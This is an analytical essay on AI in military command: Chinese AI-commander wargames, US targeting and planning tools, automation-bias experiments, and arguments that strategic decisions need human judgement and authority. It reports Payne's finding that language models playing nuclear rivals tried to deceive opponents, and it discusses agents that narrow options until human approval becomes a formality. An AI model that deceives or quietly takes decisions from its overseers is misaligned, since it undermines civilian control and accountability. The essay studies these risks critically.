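The third Chinese reason, which has no equivalent in Western militaries, is the Communist Party's control of the PLA, summed up in the old slogan "the Party commands the gun". An AI with independent authority over troops would be a second commander that the Party had not chosen for its loyalty.

Lim found that arguments in operational language outnumbered arguments about Party control in PLA Daily by well over twenty to one. He warns against concluding that politics doesn't matter, since professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's role in battle is also defending the standing of officers against algorithms and politicians.

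The political reason appears more openly in reports about an AI commander at a military university in Shijiazhuang, in northern China. Researchers described it in a Chinese simulation journal in May 2024. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the software imitates a real commander's thinking and holds "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large computer wargames. The same report links the software's role in the games to the principle that the Party commands the gun. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes an arrangement that gives drones and robot dogs more freedom to move and fire but keeps people in command at headquarters.

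The PLA tests its plans for places such as Taiwan in simulations. A campaign-sized game needs senior commanders to react to unexpected events, but few are available. The software stands in for them so that the researchers can run the plan and see where it fails.

The software exercises autonomous command, the top rung of the ladder, but only inside the game. The project shows that Chinese researchers find an AI commander useful and that they accept a political limit on where it may operate. It doesn't show that the software would command well in a real war, which would depend on how closely the simulation resembles one.

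Party control is also a less reliable barrier to AI command than it looks. Lim's earlier paper, *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* (2024), traced Xi's military reforms partly to a belief that the Party had delegated too much authority to the PLA and supervised it too little. The summary of PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) reflects that concern, allowing authority to shift between levels only under centralised, unified command. A leader who worries mainly about disobedient generals might prefer software that passes on his wishes exactly, since the Party would keep control of the military with fewer people in between. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA to seek AI-enabled command as a way round disloyalty.

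### Missing generals

Xi has removed many of those people already. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, a discipline specialist who had never commanded troops in the field, was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

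UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* reports that Georgetown University researchers examined more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for decision-support software that might make up for officers' lack of combat experience. According to Lim, three researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, further conclude that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to such software to compensate. That motive is the researchers' inference, and buying decision aids is far from giving them authority.

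Xi's own statements add to this pressure. Two weeks after he called for human control of AI, reports appeared that he had told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should use autonomous technology and AI more widely. The two statements are compatible, but officers who want promotion will probably find the second easier to act on.

*Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) describes an essay in *China Military Science*, China's leading defence journal, by a Major General Zhu, who heads the army's engineering university. Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The summary does not make clear whether this means shooting down missiles or directing a battle. Scholars writing in the same journal made a milder proposal, in which people and machines decide together and software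 helps commanders draw up plans.

Tests have gone furthest with staff work. In *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, Агеев describes a "digital chief of staff" from China's National University of Defence Technology, named after the officer who advises a commander. In simulated landings against five officers with twelve years' service, it reportedly completed the decision cycle 43 per cent faster and stayed over 90 per cent accurate under jamming. The report is short and muddled, crediting the speed to the software in one place and to the officers using it in another.

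Lim doubts that such systems can make up for the purge, because their data may be unreliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Software that relies on readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records would produce confident advice based on those exaggerations. Target recognition would suffer less, since it is trained mostly on sensor data. PLA Daily writers often discuss fabricated data, and 24 articles used the term in the first half of 2026, but Lim found none that connected the purge to the data military AI depends on. The writers may not see the problem, or they may think it unwise to write about it.

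### Russia

There is much less evidence on Russia. The Russian defence ministry adopted a concept for weapon systems with AI in 2022, and Russian diplomats later circulated it at the United Nations. Like Directive 3000.09, the concept covers weapons but not who commands. Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for nuclear retaliation, is a separate matter and far older than modern AI.

The most direct statement about command itself comes from an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, in a Persian version that فراهانی published on an Iranian news site. According to the article, Russia's developers and military leaders, or perhaps developers and leaders in general, currently hold to the principle that AI assists while a person makes the final decision and bears responsibility for it. The article also warns that a commander may trust the software blindly and so hand over the decision in practice.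 A broadcaster's article is weaker evidence than one in PLA Daily, and there is no Russian counterpart to Lim's count to show whether the view is typical.

The article's main Russian example is Svod, a system that gathers data from satellites, drones and electronic reconnaissance and offers commanders options on a digital map. RT's text describes it as practically replacing a command post at the operational level, while the Chinese writers, from the National Defence University, place it at the tactical level. At either level, an officer chooses among the options it recommends.

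Those Chinese authors attribute more autonomy to Russian weapons. They write that operators of Geran-2 and Lancet drones in Ukraine need only mark out an area and set limits, and a swarm can then search and attack by itself. If this is accurate, Russia lets weapons act within set limits in combat, at least in the air, but that is still well short of letting software command forces. The evidence that Russian doctrine withholds command from AI is therefore mainly that no known text grants it.

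## What does AI already do in military headquarters, and do commanders still decide?

By 2026, American headquarters were using AI to find targets, combine intelligence and draft documents, and the US Air Force was testing software that writes battle plans. Pentagon officials say a person still makes every critical decision. How much that person decides depends on which choices the software has already made before they are asked to approve the plan.

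### One strike in the strait

Suppose a missile battery on the far shore has hit a tanker, and the government allows the admiral to destroy the battery. The admiral's staff must find the launchers, draft plans for attacking them, compare the plans, issue an order and check the result.

AI has gone furthest in finding targets. The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI programme. It uses computer vision to recognise objects in images and combines the results with other data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff, though some of those staff were presumably checking each other's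 work.

Other armies have similar tools. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta to merge battlefield data and recommend actions. In Gaza, Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision in advance, for a whole list of targets at once.

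The admiral could face the same choice. A system set to flag anything with at least a 60 per cent chance of being a launcher will find more launchers than one set to 95 per cent, but it will also mistake more cement lorries for launchers. Whoever picks the number partly decides who gets killed, perhaps weeks before anyone approves a strike.

Once the staff know where the launchers are, they draft courses of action, which are alternative outline plans. Aircraft might attack from the north, or a destroyer might fire missiles after a cyberattack on the battery's radar. Software can now draft these plans in seconds and help compare them. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems ranked their own recommendations by how well they fit the situation and the commander's intent. The systems can only have used intent that someone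 had written down, which leaves out unstated limits like the one that kept the captain from shelling the harbour.

Pentagon staff have been able to use general-purpose AI models for writing since December 2025, through a site called GenAI.mil. The number of users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The article's examples are reports to Congress, one of which an official expected to take five hours instead of 200. An operation order is also a long document in a set format, but if a staff officer drafted one on the site, a commander would still have to issue it.

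Specialised software can also pass instructions to the forces. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) describes Lattice, a product of the American company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors. Lattice can recommend a next step, such as sending a drone for a closer look, and it turns an operator's decision into tasks for the aircraft, drones and weapons connected to it.

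There is less public evidence about the last step, checking what the strike did. Under the April 2026 targeting doctrine, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms to check its accuracy, which could help both before and after a strike.

### The network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as an "interoperable network of AI agents", according to NDTV. An agent in this sense is software built around a language model that breaks a goal into steps, uses other programs to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if necessary. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers a staff officer's question about launchers, an agent could send a drone to look for them.

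Stanley said the network would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". That leaves out much of what a headquarters does, such as choosing which tankers get an escort or moving the minesweepers, even though these decisions could also lead to deaths.

The Pentagon wants to use AI for far more than targeting. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which Davidovic quotes, calls for agents to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Much as in mission command, an admiral would state the desired effect, the limits and the timing, and the software, acting as the subordinate, would work out the tasks for each drone boat.

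These documents show what the Pentagon wants to build. They don't show how well the agents work or how many headquarters have them.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The 2026 war against Iran, which the American military calls Operation Epic Fury, gave AI its largest documented role in an American air campaign so far. Citing a March Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command used Maven extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. They say such software played a key part in letting the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

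In addition to Maven, the Pentagon had AI tools from Anthropic on its classified networks, including for use in the Iran operations, while the two argued about limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In Seck (2026), *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, credits another tool with protecting his aircraft. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but commanders have little reason to praise a tool that fails to protect their aircraft.

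None of these accounts describes software that ordered a strike. They measure how quickly information reached commanders, but not how long commanders then considered it. The pace alone could shorten that time. An officer who reviewed 200 targets in a twelve-hour day would have less than four minutes for each, even without breaks.

One strike in the campaign hit an elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The June report that NDTV carried gives no finding on whether AI selected the target, failed to flag the school or had nothing to do with the strike. Maven's use elsewhere in the campaign doesn't establish whether AI played a part in this strike. Investigators would need to find out who or what first proposed the target, how old the data was, what the software displayed and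 what the people who approved the strike checked.

The same report mentions targeting experts who hope that more AI would prevent some errors. For example, software could compare every target with public maps and refer anything odd to a person. This might catch a school that the military's own database still lists as part of a base, though it would prevent a strike only if someone acted on the warning. It is one of the better arguments for AI in targeting because the check would give people a reason to stop, whereas most of the other software in the process is there to save time.

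### Software against staff officers

The best public evidence on AI planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In two rounds in 2025, six companies and one in-house Air Force team built planning tools, and the organisers compared the results with those of people working without them.

The second round dealt only with choosing the best available weapon for a target the staff had already identified. The developers watched crews do this unaided and had two weeks to build software. The third round was broader. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship.

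| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Write whole courses of action |
| Time for software | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Usable results from software | About as accurate as people | 97% for the best tool |
| Usable results from people | About as accurate as software | 48% |
| Who judged the results | The Air Force | The Air Force |

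The software was faster by all accounts, but the figures for the second round vary widely. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the machines were 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put it at about 400 times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gave times of ten seconds for the software and sixteen minutes for humans, a 96-fold difference. The figures may differ because one is based on options and another on whole tasks. Any of these speeds would cut a quarter of an hour to a minute or less for the admiral.

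The quality of the software's recommendations is harder to judge. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account of the second round, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, and the organisers believed that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. But Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, told reporters that some plans were not completely viable, for instance because they proposed using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

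Henley's comparison of 97 per cent with 48, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, comes from the third round. It compares the best tool with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems lay outside the operators' normal training, and one participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the winning tool had converted all of it into a form its software could process.

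Clouds had exposed the software's mistakes in the second round, but in the third the simulation still could not include weather properly, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The score of 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence of whether the software had learned to account for weather.

But some of the unfairness was realistic, because wars also present tired people with unfamiliar problems and too much to read. Ohlund's point that "the computer does not forget" would hold in the strait as well as in Las Vegas. Software that can supply the range of every missile at any hour would be useful to any staff, even if a rested expert could outperform it.

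The Air Force judged the plans in its own experiment, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges or explains what made a plan viable. The judges might have known which plans came from machines. The result would be much more convincing if independent judges had scored the plans against published criteria without knowing which ones came from machines.

Even a perfect score for writing courses of action would cover only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model of planning sets out for producing a plan that forces can carry out. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for use by real planning staffs. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, thought some of the machine's plans were about 80 per cent of a solution and a good starting point. A later experiment, in 2026, combined tools from earlier rounds and was limited by authority rather than skill. Edwards (2026),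 in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that air battle managers may not launch space or cyber operations themselves. A machine can write a plan that combines air, space and cyber operations, but a human planner still has to get permission from the people in charge of each.

### How approval can become a formality

In the second round of DASH, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 ways to hit a missile battery, so the software has to select which ones to show. If it shows three, it has filtered out about 297 before the commander decides.

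*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that when AI is used in intelligence and surveillance work, the options it selects can narrow a decision before any human review begins. According to the paper, risk rises when people stop engaging with what a system does, not simply because the system is more autonomous. A person can be formally in the loop and contribute almost nothing to the decision. Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, Military Times reported.

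Davidovic thinks agents make the problem much worse, because they take over initiative and interpretation. Suppose the admiral asks an agent to watch for anything on the coast that might fire on the convoy. The agent decides what counts as a threat and sends a drone to look at a road. Radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38, and the agent concludes that both have detected the same lorry. It then decides it has enough evidence and marks a launcher on the map. The admiral may study the map carefully before approving a strike, but by then the agent has already made the judgements that led it to label the lorry a launcher.

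She argues that militaries can't justify using agents based on language models to merge data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, because human judgement no longer has enough effect on those parts of the process. She considers a ban unrealistic, though, and looks for other ways to reduce the danger. She also acknowledges that no public evidence shows such an agent at the centre of Lattice, so part of her case concerns systems that militaries are likely to build rather than ones known to be in use.

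Commanders have never seen the raw data. Even without AI, a human staff discards most of the options and interprets blurred photographs before an admiral sees anything, so narrowing the choice can't be wrong in itself. But the admiral can ask the officer who identified a launcher in a photograph how sure she is, and she can get into trouble if she was careless. A second officer may also disagree with her. If every headquarters uses the same AI agent, the same mistake can appear on all their maps at once, where it will look like confirmation.

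### What the cadets did

People may also show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to doubt it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either error can cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under stress.

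Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. One of them, Michael Horowitz, led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

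In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for skill, age and other differences, they estimated 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

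The cadets also rightly paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was thoroughly tested, while it made hardly any difference whether it was a machine or a person. The young members of the public responded to neither factor.

The result for algorithm aversion is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were much more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. However, their total of 516 trials for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with an AI adviser. The count seems to treat cadets who answered correctly, and kept their answer when the AI agreed,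 as having rejected its advice. If so, the true rate of aversion was much lower.

The experiment supports the reply that trained officers can rely on AI selectively. Cadets at West Point study human-machine teaming, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. But the researchers can't show that the training caused the difference, because cadets also choose a military career and pass a demanding selection process. None of the cadets in the sample had yet served as an officer.

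It is also much easier to check whether a plane has been identified correctly than whether a plan is sound. The cadets had a guide to the right answer in front of them, but an admiral choosing among three options for a strike has no such guide, and the best option may be missing from the list. The experiment didn't test that sort of failure, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

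Better software might make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a planning tool is right 97 times in 100, an admiral may stop checking its plans, and the three wrong ones will look much the same as the rest.

### Who tells the admiral what to trust?

The cadets could be selective because the researchers told them how well tested each adviser was. In a headquarters, that information has to come from the people who test the software and monitor it once units are using it. The Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that seven of the ten posts in the responsible-AI division were empty, which suggests that the Pentagon has too few such people.

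The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing other AI guidance, and it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors were concerned that parts of the Pentagon interpreted the guidance differently.

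Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon had accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being reorganised.

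In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right that a perfect system is useless if it arrives after the war. But seven more people in an oversight office seem unlikely to slow the Pentagon down, and their work could speed up adoption by giving officers reason to trust a tool. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the Pentagon should treat responsible AI and AI that works in operations as the same thing, and that troops need to learn when it is inappropriate to leave a decision to a machine.

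Annett and Giordano would require human checkpoints before an operation escalates past set thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and logs that auditors can read later. Auditors could use such logs to check whether approval has become a formality, by looking at how long commanders spent on each plan and how often they changed or refused one. A refusal rate close to zero might mean that the software was excellent or that commanders had stopped reading the plans, so auditors would also need to insert bad plans during exercises and see who noticed them.

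## Why do strategic decisions need political judgement and political authority?

Testing can show how far an admiral should trust a plan, but it can't settle whether a government should go to war to keep a strait open. The two main arguments for leaving that question to people are that strategy requires judgement that nobody can fully work out in advance, and that nobody has given a machine the right to decide. Writers often conflate these arguments, although they have different weaknesses.

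### War as policy

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* appeared in 1832 after his death, described war as a continuation of policy by other means. A government fights to get something, and what it wants determines how much violence makes sense. The argument from judgement starts there:

1. Military force serves political aims, and its value depends on how well it serves them.
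2. Those aims conflict with each other, and they change while the war is going on.
3. Nobody can state beforehand how much of one aim to give up for another in every situation that may arise.
4. Someone therefore has to keep weighing the aims for as long as the war lasts.

Moltke, the Prussian field marshal who wanted commanders to work from general directives, accepted only part of the first premise. He thought political leaders should set the aim at the start of a war and return to settle the peace, leaving the general free in between. If he was right, a government could write its order about the strait, hand it to an AI and wait. The siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871 is good evidence against him, because even the method of taking the city was a question of foreign policy. Moltke was content to starve the city, while Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, pressed for a bombardment because a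 long siege might give other powers time to intervene.

The Korean War illustrates the second premise. In June 1950 the United States and its partners fought to push North Korea back over the 38th parallel. By October they were winning and wanted to unite the country. Then Chinese troops came in, and by the spring of 1951 Washington was willing to settle for roughly the old border. An AI that kept to the June aim would have stopped at the parallel in October, against the government's wishes and quite possibly with a better result. Changing the aim of a war can be a mistake, but someone still has to be in a position to change it.

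### What a forecast leaves out

The third premise needs the most defence. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape on the coast is a launcher or how the other state will respond to a strike. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

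Suppose the government must choose between striking the missile batteries on the mainland and escorting convoys while it negotiates. A small ally on the near shore lends the fleet a harbour. The ally expects to suffer the retaliation for any strike on the mainland, so it has asked the government not to launch one. The numbers below are invented, and one point of harm is as bad as losing a tanker.

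| | Strike the batteries | Escort and negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| If it goes well | 80% chance, cost 10 | 70% chance, cost 30 |
| If it goes badly | 20% chance, cost 100 | 30% chance, cost 70 |
| Average cost, ignoring the ally | 28 | 42 |
| Chance of losing the ally's trust | 70% | 0% |
| Average cost if that trust is worth 10 | 35 | 42 |
| Average cost if that trust is worth 40 | 56 | 42 |

The strike is better if the ally's trust is worth 10 points, the escort is better if it is worth 40, and the two are equal at 20. Two ministers could therefore accept every forecast and still disagree about what to do because they value that trust differently. Forecasts still matter, because even at 40 points the strike would be better if the chance of losing the ally's trust fell below 35 per cent.

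The table also contains two less obvious judgements. Someone decided that a wider war was as bad as losing a hundred tankers, and someone chose to compare the plans by their averages. A cautious government might instead reject any plan with a one-in-five chance of a wider war.

Some judgements are easy to make in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay contrast diagnoses that lead straight to a standard treatment with conditions like diabetes, where the right treatment varies with the patient. A frigate's missile defence is like the first kind, because nearly everyone agrees on what to do about a missile heading for the ship. Goldfarb and Lindsay put strategy and command at the other extreme, where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, and expect people to keep the advantage there. They also expect enemies to attack whatever the judgement depends on. For example, if the state on the far shore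 learned how much weight its opponent gave to the ally, it would probably threaten the ally.

Their essay predates the current language models, and its description of nearly every impressive achievement in AI as a triumph of prediction is now dated. A model asked about the strait today will readily put a value on the ally's trust and give reasons for it. It is no longer plausible that machines can't produce answers to questions of judgement. But the distinction between the two kinds of question still holds, because better data about the strait would not reveal how much this government ought to care about its ally.

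### Writing the aims down

Governments already write down some of these values. Rules of engagement are judgements made in advance, and Goldfarb and Lindsay treat them and mission objectives as the main example of specifying payoffs. A cabinet could go much further by giving an AI its treaties, the minutes of its meetings and a few hundred worked cases, and telling it to ask whenever something looked new. A language model wouldn't need a number for everything, because it could read that the ally matters a great deal and draw sensible conclusions.

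Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that rules could capture what a good officer does. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers whom the law allows it to attack, yet miss the features of the scene that would make a person ask whether to attack them at all. Wood and Rebera think people respond to such features through trained intuition that can't be written down. If it could, they add, engineers would probably have coded it into the machines already.

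That last step is weak, because a model trained on examples can learn patterns that nobody wrote as rules. Language models, for example, learned to write English even though few people can state the rules of its grammar.

A better reply is that the cabinet may have nothing definite to write down. Its order about the strait was one sentence long, and that may be why everyone agreed to it. The finance minister wanted oil to flow, the foreign minister wanted to reassure the ally, and the prime minister wanted to look firm before an election. None of them had decided how many sailors' lives the ally's trust was worth. They will work that out by arguing when the choice arrives, and settling it in writing beforehand might have split the cabinet. An AI that filled the gap by itself would be making policy. The argument requires only that the AI leave the judgement to the cabinet, which it could do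 by asking.

Asking ministers for a decision works only if they have time to answer. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the US National Defense University, describes how AI that filters information, ranks the options and speeds up commitment can "compress opportunities for political intervention".

Political leaders can lose options even when no one has given the software authority. If a headquarters rules out an option at four in the morning, the cabinet can't consider it when it meets at nine.

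### Tired leaders

It follows from the argument that someone must keep weighing the aims, but not that this must be a human. Leaders in a war are short of sleep, frightened for their careers and often wrong about their enemies. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) accept in *Prediction and Judgment* that clear judgement may be missing in war. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, want advanced AI to shape strategic command decisions, even though officers might then carry out "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies".

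*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that this hope rests on a mistake about logic. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases, but they think war demands abduction, finding the best explanation for incomplete and surprising evidence. Suppose every fishing boat on the far shore stays in port one morning. Past data link empty waters to storms and holidays, but the weather is calm and it isn't a holiday. A good officer might guess that someone has warned the crews about mines. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data and computing power won't make AI much use in tactical or strategic command.

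Hunter and Bowen limited their claim to "narrow" AI and dismissed general AI as science fiction. The claim now looks weaker in one respect, because a current language model given the facts about the fishing boats would very likely suggest mines. If the model's guesses are good, it matters little to the admiral whether it reached them by abduction or by an elaborate form of induction. Hunter and Bowen may still be right that war produces situations unlike anything in the training data, but that now needs testing.

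Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, takes a more open view. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear states, and found that they reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. Thinking about other minds is much of what strategists do. But Payne doesn't conclude that states should put models in charge. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He expects models to advise strategists and to enter combat decisions at lower levels.

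An AI model's skill at one task is also a poor guide to its skill at another. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites test results in which a model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and failed twice on a task that takes a person ten seconds. Human generals have uneven skills too, but their colleagues usually have some idea of their weaknesses.

Even if engineers fix all this, it would still be hard to say that an AI weighs aims better than a cabinet does. A forecast that an ally will close its harbour can be checked against what the ally does, but there is no similar check on how much the ally's trust is worth. One could judge the AI by how well it predicts what citizens would want after careful thought, and it might become good at this. But accurate predictions wouldn't give it the right to decide for them, just as a pollster who calls every election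 correctly doesn't gain the right to appoint the winner.

### The right to decide

The argument from authority doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything:

1. A decision to go to war, widen it or end it puts at risk the lives of people who don't make the decision.
2. Nobody may decide such things for a people without authority that comes from them.
3. Skill doesn't supply that authority.
4. No people has given it to an AI.
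5. So an AI may not make these decisions, even if it would make them well.

A financial adviser who moves a client's savings without permission has done wrong even if the savings double. Democracies apply the same principle to their generals and call it civilian control. Elected politicians set the aims, and officers pursue them or resign.

President Harry Truman enforced political authority over strategy in April 1951, when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in China and blockade its coast. He had reason to trust his judgement, since the Joint Chiefs had doubted his plan to land at Inchon, and the landing had turned the war around. But in March he upset Truman's plan to offer talks by issuing his own public demand to the enemy, and then a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised the government's policy. The dismissal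 was very unpopular, but Truman had the right to decide whether to attack China, regardless of whether an attack would have worked. If he was wrong, voters could punish his party, as they did in 1952.

Legislatures hold part of this authority. The American constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and fund it. In 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and the prime minister dropped the plan although the law didn't oblige him to. These checks are inconsistent in practice. Congress last declared war in 1942, but presidents have fought many wars since. The White House's summary of its June memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter", with no mention of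 Congress.

The second premise is democratic, but governments that reject it can still keep command from machines for their own reasons. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, does so because it insists on controlling the armed forces itself.

### Could a legislature say yes?

Generals such as MacArthur are not elected either. Elected officials delegate authority to them, so a legislature could perhaps delegate authority to an AI as well. Democracies already give great power to unelected experts such as central bankers, who can put thousands of people out of work by raising interest rates. A statute might appoint an AI admiral for one year, confine it to a single strait, require a weekly report and let either chamber switch it off. On paper, that AI would be under tighter control than MacArthur was.

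This objection largely succeeds for an AI admiral. The fourth premise would be false, and anyone who still opposed putting one in command would need another reason, such as the admiral's unwritten limits or the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a crime.

The precedent of independent central banks gives much less support to putting an AI in the government's place. Elected politicians choose the goal that a central bank pursues, but an AI that decided whether to fight would be choosing the goal. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws, because the people gave it the power to make laws, not legislators. His argument applies at least as well to war, because members of a parliament who voted to let software decide on war would be giving away a decision that voters had elected them to make.

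Delegation also has to be reversible in practice. Liang mentions a proposal from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, included in the Senate committee's draft defence bill, for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* raises a related worry, drawn from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that moral judgement deteriorates without practice. If no officer had commanded a fleet for ten years, Congress might have the legal right to switch off the AI admiral but no one able to replace it.

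So far legislators have been more interested in limiting AI than in giving it command, but they have been selective about the limits. According to Liang, the Senate committee's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions doesn't cover nuclear targeting, though a separate bill would.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress had not settled what the military may do with AI when a supplier tried to set its own limits. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the label allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from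 its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other federal agencies could keep using it.

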